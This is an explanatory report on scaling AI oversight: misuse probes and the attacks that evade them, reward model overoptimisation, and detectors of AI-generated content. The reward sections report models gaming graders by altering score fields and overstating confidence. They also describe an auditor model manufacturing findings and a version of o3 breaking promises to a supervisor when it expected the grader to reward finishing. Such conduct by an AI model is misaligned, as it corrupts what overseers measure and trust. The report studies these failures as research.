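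The team compared the probe with three general-purpose language models, including Kimi K3, a large open model from China. They set every monitor to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set.

| Test | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Conversations with harmful passages caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Single harmful requests caught | 78.7% | 75.5% |
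| Single harmless requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The probe was much better than the language models at finding the harmful part of a conversation, but only slightly better at detecting that a conversation contained one. It also raised more false alarms on single requests and ordinary coding. The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the language models had no special training for this task and gave each passage only one quick check.

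Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had worked on Beam. If the attacks that the probe flagged in time are counted as blocked, the success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But at least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, and the attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe.

Even a tiny probe adds some overhead. When the probe shared the four chips that ran Beam, output fell by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth chip cut the loss to 0.6%, but output per chip was about 20% lower than without the probe. The overhead of moving data and waiting for scores can therefore be far greater than the probe's share of FLOPs suggests.

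Developers now use similar designs for other kinds of monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's internal traffic with activation probes first, then a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect in real time when a model is cheating on its task.

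The compute needed to run misuse classifiers is growing no faster than the compute needed to run the models they guard. A probe uses a smaller share of compute as models grow, and a cascade's second stage can be as large as the guarded model without adding much compute if the probe passes on only a few per cent of traffic. The evidence on effectiveness is weaker. Anthropic's final system is the only one that uses a probe and has undergone extensive human red-teaming, and no published test has measured how large a classifier must be to hold its miss rate steady against adaptive attackers across several generations of models.

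## Learned reward models under stronger optimisation

A misuse classifier fails when an attacker finds one of its mistakes. A reward model faces a more thorough search, because developers train another model to get the highest possible scores from it, and that training finds mistakes without anyone looking for them.

### From pairs of answers to a trained model

Most people find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to mark each one out of ten. Developers therefore collect pairwise comparisons, in which a labeller reads a question and two answers and picks one. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer that turns a question x and an answer y into a single score, r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, converts two scores into the probability that the labeller picks the first answer:

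P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the sigmoid function. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

If the reward model scores two answers 2.0 and 0.5, the difference of 1.5 corresponds to an 82% chance that the labeller picks the first. The loss is 0.20 if the labeller picks the first answer and 1.70 if they pick the second. Adding 10 to every score would not change the probability or the loss, because both depend only on the difference between scores.

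Developers then use the scores to improve a second model, called the policy. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers and the developer's software keeps the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the policy itself so that it writes high-scoring answers more often.

Errors in the scores matter more as this optimisation gets stronger. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains an invented citation that makes the reward model score it above all the others. Best-of-4 selection picks such an answer 0.4% of the time, and best-of-1,000 picks one 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning can teach the policy to invent a citation in every answer.

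Random errors in a reward model do less harm than systematic ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which a score is true quality plus independent noise. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of true quality, an answer that scores 2 points above average has an expected true quality 2 × 1/1.25 = 1.6 points above average. Selecting for higher scores therefore still improves answers, but by less than the scores increase. Patterns that hold only for ordinary answers do more damage. If longer answers in the training data are usually better, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy then learns to write answers longer than any the labellers saw.

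### The overoptimisation law

Measuring this with human judges would have taken a huge number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on 90,000 of them, and optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each small one. They could then compare the policy's score from the small model with its true reward.

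They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the initial model. A KL of 3 means that a typical answer from the optimised policy is about e³, or 20, times as likely as it was at the start. For best-of-n selection there is a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 100 answers gives a KL of 3.6. Let d be the square root of the KL. The gain in true reward then follows one of two curves, where a and b are fitted separately for each method:

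- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

At first the gain rises with d. The term with b grows faster, so the gain peaks and then falls. The peak is where the derivative is zero:

- Best-of-n: a − 2b·d = 0, so d = a/(2b) and the peak gain is a²/(4b)
- Reinforcement learning: a − b·log d − b = 0, so d = e^(a/b − 1) and the peak gain is b·e^(a/b − 1)

The table works this out for invented values of a and b, with the gain in standard deviations of true reward.

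| | Best-of-n (a = 1, b = 0.2) | Reinforcement learning (a = 1, b = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| KL at the peak | 6.25 | 20 |
| Peak gain | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 25 | 148 |

In the best-of-n example, the gain peaks at about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 60,000 answers gives a gain of 1.16, slightly less than the 1.18 from choosing among 100, and takes 600 times the work. The reward model's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would think the answers were still improving.

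The best-of-n curve was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. KL isn't a fair way to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning used far more KL to get the same improvement.

### Larger reward models, more labels and a larger policy

Larger reward models had a lower b. With reinforcement learning, a barely changed with size, and each tenfold increase in parameters lowered b by roughly the same amount. Even a small drop in b can move the peak a lot, because b sits inside an exponent. If b in the table fell from 0.4 to 0.3, the peak gain would rise from 1.79 to 3.09 and the KL at the peak from 20 to 106. For the same reason, a small error in estimating b produces a large error in a developer's estimate of how far it is safe to optimise.

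More labels also helped, though a and b followed no clean formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons substantially improved the true reward, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

Policy size mattered surprisingly little. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using a reward model with only 12 million, which is 1% of the smaller policy's size and 0.2% of the larger one's. The larger policy gained less because its answers were better to begin with, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between the reward model's score and the true reward. A reward model with 3 billion parameters gave similar results.

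This is direct evidence that a reward model doesn't have to grow in step with the policy. But it comes from two policy sizes, and neither policy was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately. The researchers warned that their law might stop holding once models could do this.

Developers often penalise the policy for moving away from the initial model. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It gave no better true reward at any given KL divergence from the initial model, although the researchers suspected this result depended on their settings.

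Fresh labels look more promising. Suppose a developer divides the same distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model on the latest policy's answers before each one. Each stage adds (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), so the total is:

R(d) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

In the example above, using two stages instead of one would raise the gain from 1.79 to 3.03. The formula assumes that a and b stay the same at every stage. The formula must fail at some point, because otherwise adding stages could increase the gain without limit.

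### Tests on newer models

The curve for reinforcement learning also describes direct alignment methods, which train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the true reward and found that the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, which is one reason to expect larger reward models to be less prone to overoptimisation.

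Larger reward models are better at some judgements but not others. *WorldPM* (2025) trained preference models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million comparisons from public forums. The models got steadily better at spotting answers with deceptive features as data and size increased. On questions with well-defined answers, only the larger models improved. Performance on subjective preferences, which came from small groups of people or from AI, showed no trend. The first two results are good news for safety, since a policy strongly optimised against a reward model will produce answers that look right but aren't. The lack of a trend on subjective preferences may be due more to the tests than to the models, because a small group's tastes are hard to predict at any model size.

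*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) comes closest to a modern repeat of the 2022 experiment. The team used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the source of true reward, and trained smaller reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then applied best-of-n selection to as many as 8,192 answers per question and recorded the highest true reward reached.

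That peak grew with the square root of the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. The logarithm of M explained almost as much, 99.0%, but fitted less well for the two larger reward models.

There is a simple way to see why the returns are so poor. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of 100 is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9. Comparisons help a developer find the best answers, but better answers get rarer very quickly. Aouad and colleagues prove that under their assumptions no method can gain more than:

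σ_R × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ_R is the standard deviation of true reward, K is the allowed KL, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise the gain by only 40%. Doubling the gain achieved with 1,000 comparisons would take 1,000⁴, or a trillion, comparisons.

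The formula also implies that once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving further from the initial model can't raise the upper limit and may do harm. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify optimising by only about 2.3 more units of KL.

The pattern held when the team added random errors to the labels, so that about a third differed from the clean ones, although the peak followed the formula a little less closely. The experiment has two important limitations. An AI model stood in for human judgement, as in 2022, and the team selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy by reinforcement learning.

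### When better scores don't mean better behaviour

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held out from training. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their sizes and amounts of training data. They found only weak evidence for this. The held-out answers come from roughly the same source as the training answers, but optimisation moves the policy towards answers that neither set contains.

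In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation separately. One measured how concerning the findings were, and the other checked whether the auditor had identified a behaviour planted in the target. Both failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established.

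Comparing two investigations of the same target worked better. The training also had to include targets with nothing to find, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. When such targets made up half of the training, the small auditor scored 72.7 on audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6. The form of the reward and the choice of examples mattered more than the size of the model being trained. That lesson also applies to reward models trained on human comparisons, although the scores here came from AI judges.

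Ordinary test results may not reveal the problem. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four test environments in which language models learned shortcuts, such as overstating how sure they were or altering a score field they could access. In some cases, the normal performance score held steady or improved while the shortcut spread. Some shortcuts persisted into later training or became harder to remove.

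### Models that track their grader

All of this assumes that the policy drifts into exploiting a reward model's mistakes. A more capable policy might work out what its grader (a reward model, a scoring program or a monitor) rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect, because a model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers behave identically as long as the two agree. Telling the model in its prompt what the grader wants isn't a reliable test either, since it may suspect a trick. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, changed the model's beliefs through training instead:

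1. They wrote articles, papers and textbook passages in which graders reward one behaviour and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each showed the behaviour.

The team's companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, defines this difference as the "grader gap". If a model uses a certain coding style 70% of the time when it believes the grader likes it and 30% when it believes the grader dislikes it, the gap is 40 percentage points. The swap matters because one set of documents could change the model's style just by mentioning it often.

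The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader. Their preferences between two authorities changed comparatively little when neither was the grader. The starkest result came from an honesty test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it.

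| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version can look very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it predicts the grader will reward. A tester using a grader known to reward honesty would see it break promises only 9% of the time. A larger or more accurate reward model wouldn't fix this by itself, because a reward-seeking model would still get the maximum score from a perfect grader.

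Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. After Redwood Research, another safety organisation, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit its tests, the model's average gap on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed much less in a version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 with similar training, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned the cheating less thoroughly.

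It isn't clear how general the trend is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, which has public versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or o3 may be unusual. The o3 result also comes from versions without safety training, so it doesn't show how the finished product behaves. OpenAI has reported separately that by the end of capabilities training, some models reasoned so elaborately about oversight that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was being tested.

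One explanation for the trend is that training has become more varied. *Physics of RL*, an essay built around a mathematical toy model, proposes that diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. If 10,000 training episodes are split evenly among ten kinds of task, a habit that works on only one kind is useful in 1,000 episodes, but if they are split among 1,000 kinds, it is useful in only ten. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in all 10,000, so its advantage over narrower habits grows with the number of kinds of task. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if the training is diverse enough, and the diversity required follows a power law.

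Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, makes this kind of argument more formal. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training set-ups and models. Such measurements could help test whether varied training makes reward-seeking more common. If it does, training a policy on a wider range of tasks, the usual remedy when it has learned a narrow shortcut, could encourage it to learn a more general one. Developers could at least use the framework to find out which part of their training is responsible.

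### How large a reward model, and whose labels

Compute is unlikely to be the main obstacle. By the approximations used earlier, a policy with N parameters takes 2N FLOPs to write each token and 6N to learn from it. A reward model of the same size takes 2N FLOPs to read the token, adding 25% to the total compute. One a tenth of the size adds 2.5%. If the reward model stays at the same fraction of the policy's size, its compute grows in proportion to the policy's, with an exponent of 1.

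Reward models that reason in writing before they give a score use more compute. Suppose a reward model as large as the policy, with N parameters, writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning about a 1,000-token answer. It then processes 3,000 tokens at 2N operations each, which adds 75% to the training compute. That is a large increase but a possible one, and a smaller reasoning model would add proportionally less.

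Labels are harder to scale. According to the formula from Aouad and colleagues, the number of comparisons has to grow exponentially with the distance that the policy moves. A training run that moves the policy 5 more units of KL needs e⁵, or about 148, times as many comparisons. Real reward models may need fewer, because the proof assumes that the quality of one answer can't be used to predict the quality of any other. Developers can also use cheap data for part of the training. In *WorldPM*, training on forum data improved later training on specialised sets of 7,000 to 800,000 comparisons, so they can save experts for the judgements that forum users can't make.

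More labels don't help when the labellers make the same mistake. If a random third of the labels favour the worse answer, the errors average out. But if most labellers prefer an elegant proof with a hidden gap, a million labels just teach the reward model that preference more accurately. Reviewers approved ChatGPT's flawed training answers as "flawless", which shows that this happens even on fairly ordinary work. Neither the 2022 experiment nor its 2026 successor could detect this problem, because both treated the labelling model's judgments as correct by definition.

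No one has published a cost exponent for reward models on current policies. The existing evidence suggests that a reward model can grow in proportion to the policy, or perhaps more slowly, provided developers limit optimisation and keep collecting comparisons on the policy's latest answers. As tasks get harder, only experts who can still tell which answer is better can provide those comparisons. The o3 results suggest that even correct labels may not stop a strong policy from learning to optimise for the grader's score instead of the intended task.

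## Detecting AI-generated text, images, audio and video

A detector of generated content only has to establish whether a person or an AI made something, while a reward model judges how good an answer is, whoever wrote it. Teachers, editors and fraud investigators use detectors, as do AI developers who want to keep machine-written text out of their training data. Better generators could defeat these tools however much compute the detectors used, because a perfect imitation of human work would contain no trace of AI to find.

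### What text detectors look for

Pangram and Originality.ai, two well-known commercial detectors, are classifiers trained on texts labelled as written by people or by AI models. Such a classifier can be small. *DACTYL* (Thorat and Caines, 2025) describes a competition won with a model of only 82 million parameters, which caught 97.7% of AI-written texts at a false positive rate of 5%.

A classifier needs labelled training text that resembles the text it will be used on. Otherwise it may learn the quirks of one dataset. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) built classifiers that reached an F1 score of 0.97 on one benchmark but did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of writing and text from unfamiliar generators. The most important features also differed between datasets.

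The training method can matter as much as the data. Thorat and Caines trained one classifier with the usual loss, binary cross-entropy, and another to score AI texts above human ones. The first did slightly better on student essays like those in its training data. On essays from another source, the first misclassified at least 91% of the human-written ones as AI, while the second misclassified as few as 0.66% and caught about the same share of AI essays as the first.

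Statistical tests need no labelled examples. They rely on the probabilities that a language model assigns to each token of a text, since AI models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. The usual measure is log-perplexity, the average of −log(probability) over all the tokens, which is low for predictable text. But an unusual topic makes any text less predictable, whoever wrote it. A test called Binoculars corrects for this with a second model:

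score = (log-perplexity of the text for model 1) / (cross-perplexity of models 1 and 2)

Cross-perplexity measures how surprising model 1's predictions are to model 2, so it also rises when the topic is unusual. Suppose an AI-written passage on an ordinary topic has a log-perplexity of 0.9 and a cross-perplexity of 1.2. Its score is the ratio of the two, 0.75. An AI-written passage on an unusual topic might have values of 1.8 and 2.4, which also give 0.75. A human-written passage on the ordinary topic might have 1.3 and 1.2, which give 1.08. Log-perplexity alone would rank the AI passage on the unusual topic as more human than the human one, but the ratio separates them correctly.

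These tests no longer work well. *LLMTrace* (Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues, 2025) compared them with a trained classifier on English and Russian texts from 38 generators. The classifier was right 98.5% of the time, against 66.3% for the best statistical test and 49.3% for Binoculars. The comparison favours the classifier, because it was trained on the same collection, while Binoculars used its default threshold for English. But even on the English texts, Binoculars was right only 60.3% of the time.

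A watermark works only if the generator's developer adds it. In a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, software uses a secret key and the previous token to put part of the vocabulary on a "green list" before the model chooses each new token. The model is then more likely to choose green tokens. Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens in a text. If half the vocabulary is green each time, a person who writes 200 tokens will use about 100 green ones, give or take 7. The chance of using 140 or more by luck is below one in 100 million.

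### A ceiling on detection, and the reply

Classifiers and statistical tests look for unintended differences between human and AI text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proved that the size of this difference limits how well any detector can perform. The paper measures it by total variation distance (TV), the largest gap, over all sets of texts, between the probability that an AI text is in the set and the probability that a human text is. If 30% of AI texts and 20% of human texts belong to some set, and no other set has a larger gap, TV is 0.1. TV ranges from 0, when the two sources are identical, to 1, when they never produce the same text.

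Every detector flags some set of texts, so the share of AI texts it catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV:

share caught ≤ false positive rate + TV

AUROC is the area under the curve of the share caught, plotted against the false positive rate. Since the share caught can't exceed 1, the largest possible area is:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At a TV of 0.1, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is not much better than guessing. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% would catch at most 11% of AI texts. Catching 90% of them at that rate requires a TV of at least 0.89. The ceiling applies to the best possible detector, so a larger classifier or more training data can't raise it.

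This is a problem for detection only if better models write more like people. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed they do and offered some evidence. The estimated total variation distance between GPT-2's output and ordinary web text fell as the model got larger, and small networks trained on artificial text showed the same trend. But those models had learned only to imitate text. Developers now also train chatbots to produce answers that people or graders score highly, which can make their writing less like most people's.

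Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues accept the formula in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) but dispute the pessimistic conclusion drawn from it. The formula covers a single text, while an investigator who suspects that a social media account is a bot can collect hundreds of its posts. The total variation (TV) distance between two collections of texts rises towards 1 as the collections grow, and so does the ceiling on detector performance. Detection therefore remains possible unless the two sources are identical. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) makes the same criticism and adds that the original result ignores the length of the text.

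For example, suppose a phrase appears in 55% of AI posts and 45% of human posts, and nothing else differs. TV is then 0.1. A detector that checks one post for the phrase has an AUROC of 0.55. If it counts the phrase in 25 posts from the same account, its AUROC is 0.76. With 100 posts it is 0.92, and with 400 it is above 0.99.

Chakraborty and colleagues calculate that the number of texts needed grows as 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples the number needed. The table combines this with the ceiling for a single text.

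| TV | Highest possible AUROC, one text | Most AI texts caught at 1% false positives | Texts needed, compared with TV = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% | 1× |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 4× |
| 0.05 | 0.549 | 6% | 16× |
| 0.01 | 0.510 | 2% | 400× |

If models came to write almost exactly like people, detection would need more and more text. An account that posts every hour can supply it, but a teacher with one essay can't collect 400 more by the same author. The calculation also assumes that the texts are independent. Sentences on one topic tend to provide overlapping evidence, so a long essay helps less than its length suggests. It further assumes that all the text has one source, which is false for a document written partly by a person and partly by an AI.

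In experiments with older generators, Chakraborty and colleagues raised a simple classifier's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97 by giving it two passages from the same source instead of one.

### Detectors and generators from three generations

Neither theorem shows how large TV is for current models or whether it is shrinking. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how detection has changed by using 15 language models as both writers and detectors. Two models came from 2023 and early 2024, five from 2024–25 and eight from 2026. Each wrote 1,000 texts, mostly of 150 to 300 words, on topics matched to those of 1,000 human-written texts. Each model then judged all 16,000 texts without training for the task or examples, which produced 233,428 usable verdicts.

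| Detectors from | Missed, texts by 2023–early 2024 models | Missed, texts by 2024–25 models | Missed, texts by 2026 models | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–early 2024 | 84.1% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 13.0% |
| 2024–25 | 39.9% | 39.6% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| 2026 | 7.2% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.6% |

The oldest detectors classified almost every text as human-written. Those from 2024–25 detected more AI text but also misclassified more than a third of the human texts as AI-generated. The 2026 detectors were much better at identifying both kinds of text. Average accuracy, with human and AI texts weighted equally, rose from 52.0% to 60.5% and then to 93.7%.

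Text from newer generators was harder to detect, but this effect was much smaller than the improvement from newer detectors. Detectors from 2024–25 were 61.9% accurate on text from models of the same period and 57.7% accurate on text from 2026 models. On the same two sets of texts, the accuracy of 2026 detectors fell from 95.1% to 91.5%, and the share of AI texts they missed more than doubled.

A typical 2024–25 detector would therefore have gone from missing 39.6% to missing 48.1% as the generators advanced. Replacing it with a 2026 model would have cut misses to 13.4%, with about a tenth as many false alarms.

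Accuracy varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 99.2% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B did slightly worse than chance. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the hardest texts to classify and Llama 3.3 the easiest. Four models were significantly better at spotting their own writing, and three were significantly worse. The human texts came from a public dataset that may have been in newer models' training data, which could have artificially lowered those models' false positive rates.

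### Why newer text is harder for some detectors

In *LLMTrace*, Tolstykh and colleagues also tested whether newer generators are harder to detect, and found no evidence that they are. They trained two detectors to mark the AI-written passages in texts written partly by humans, then plotted each detector's F1 score on each generator against the generator's release date. One detector's scores rose by 0.11 per year, and the other's showed no significant trend.

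The team doesn't conclude that newer generators are easier to detect, because the oldest generators in the test were small open models rare in the detectors' training data, while the newest were well-known commercial models common in it. Once the team took this into account, a generator's age no longer seemed to matter. This is more a judgement about the data than a controlled result. The test set contained 4,539 texts from commercial models and only 177 from open ones, so the team couldn't compare old and new generators of the same size and type.

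Both results can be right if detectors have more trouble with unfamiliar text than with new text. A general-purpose model learns what AI writing looks like from its training data, most of which predates text from models of its own generation. The 2026 models in the study by Yuan and colleagues had probably been trained on a lot of text from older chatbots and little from their contemporaries. The *LLMTrace* detectors, however, had been trained on output from most of the generators they were later tested on.

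Pangram's record fits this explanation. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's May 2026 update caught more text by the latest models, including Claude 4.7 and GPT-5.4, without raising the overall false positive rate. If those models' writing had become nearly identical to human writing, retraining would not have helped much.

A detector may not need examples from every generator. Tolstykh and colleagues removed one model family (Mistral, DeepSeek or Llama) from the training data and tested a classifier on the missing family. Its F1 score fell by at most 0.011. But the training data still contained text from other models of the same period, so this doesn't show how the classifier would handle next year's models. The newest generators in *LLMTrace* date from 2025, and it is also possible that the 2026 ones write more like people. Training a classifier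 on equal amounts of text from old and new generators of similar size would help settle the question.

### The best text detectors in 2026

Pangram's own figures are the most impressive. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026), which the company released in July, gives a false positive rate of 0.0041%, or about one human text in 24,000, and a false negative rate of 0.34%. It also gives an AUROC of 0.9916, which can't come from the same data, because a detector with those two error rates would have an AUROC of at least 0.996.

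Three other groups have tested Pangram or its rivals. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 passages that well-known writers had published before 2022, and on 297 passages that three frontier models wrote from short, plain prompts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period and on AI-written texts in languages other than English. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared Pangram 4.1 with general-purpose models on more than 36,000 documents. That study is only partly independent, because two of its authors also worked on the Pangram 4 report and another works at Google DeepMind, whose model it tested.

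| Test | Detector | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glickenhaus and colleagues | Pangram 4 | 0.0041% | 0.34% |
| Epoch AI | Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
| Epoch AI | GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 |
| Epoch AI | Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Pangram 4 | 2 of 20,100 | 29% (not in English) |
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | 3% |
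| Desai and colleagues | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 of 9,687 | 3% |

The outside tests confirm that Pangram rarely flags human writing, but they are too small to confirm its claimed rate of one in 24,000. A detector that flagged one human text in 165 would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of Epoch's 495. It would flag about 6,000 of a million human-written essays, compared with 41 at Pangram's claimed rate.

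The share of AI-generated text that detectors miss varies much more with the material. On a harder set of 297 passages, which the same three models wrote under more demanding instructions from Epoch, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. All three detectors did worst on scientific writing, where they missed about a quarter or more of the passages.

Detectors' scores also depend on what counts as AI-written. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, point out that researchers have no agreed definition and that people increasingly mix their own writing with a model's. Desai and colleagues label some texts in their benchmark as AI-written even though AI changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram applies the label "AI-assisted" only above a certain amount of editing, so the team left these lightly edited texts out of Pangram's score.

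These results also indicate how high the theoretical ceiling is. The share of AI texts caught can't exceed the false positive rate plus TV. A detector caught 97% at a false positive rate of 0.01%, so TV is at least about 0.97 for the documents in that test, which averaged about 750 words. That puts the ceiling on AUROC above 0.999. The limit Sadasivan and colleagues proved is therefore not yet a practical obstacle for ordinary AI text of that length.

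### General-purpose models as detectors

Gemini 4 Carbon matched Pangram in that comparison without being trained specifically to detect AI text. Desai and colleagues gave it and 71 other models one document at a time and asked who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o (2024) was right about the prose 55% of the time, GPT-5.2 (2025) 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) 94%. Across the 61 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, detection accuracy and general capability had a correlation of 0.94.

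This is some of the clearest evidence for symmetric scaling in AI safety. The generators improved over the same two years, but the detectors improved faster. Public benchmarks may have leaked into the models' training data, so the team also tested the models on 1,000 news articles published after all of them were released. The frontier models agreed with Pangram on 93 to 98% of the articles. This agreement is evidence of consistency more than accuracy, because nobody could verify who wrote the articles.

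The models also recognised each other's styles. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though it and the other detectors did far worse on text from smaller labs. The high accuracy suggests that frontier models are not converging on ordinary human writing, since that should make their output harder to tell apart.

General-purpose models can be cheaper than specialised detectors too. Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 at Pangram's standard price. Pangram 4 is six times as large as its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*, and its price per check rose two- to tenfold. The company reports one-fourteenth as many false positives and one-sixth as many misses, but it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from size and how much from better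 training data.

Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from their text alone, though the reviews had never been public. This ability makes it easier to catch students who cheat, but also to expose whistleblowers.

### Images, audio and video

Detectors for other media are mostly trained classifiers as well. They look for signs such as unnatural textures, inconsistent lighting, or speech that doesn't match the speaker's lip movements. The upper limit on AUROC applies to them too, since the proof holds for any two sources. A video gives a detector more evidence than a short text because it contains far more data, although consecutive frames largely repeat one another.

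For years, these detectors did very well on academic datasets and much worse on fakes circulating online. Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark by Nuria Chandra and colleagues, contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had encountered on social media or submitted to a detection service in 2024. Leading open-source detectors' AUROC was 50% lower on its video, 48% lower on its audio and 45% lower on its images than on earlier benchmarks, which removes most of their advantage over guessing.

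The academic datasets contained fakes made with older methods, often in a narrow range of settings. Copies that circulate online have also usually lost some of the original's detail, and processing applied equally to real and generated media cannot increase the total variation distance between them. Commercial detectors and detectors that the researchers trained further on the new material did better than the open-source ones, but none matched professional forensic analysts. The better results suggest that unfamiliarity was again much of the problem.

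Most people are much worse at detecting AI-generated content than professionals are. In 2024, Alexander Diel and colleagues combined the results of 56 papers and found that people were right about 56% of the time on average, which, given the uncertainty, was not clearly better than guessing. They did best on audio, at 62%, followed by video at 57% and images at 53%.

People can learn to recognise AI text, however. Jenna Russell and colleagues showed 300 articles to people who often used chatbots for writing, and the majority vote of five of them was wrong about only one. The study dates from early 2025 and used the generators of the time.

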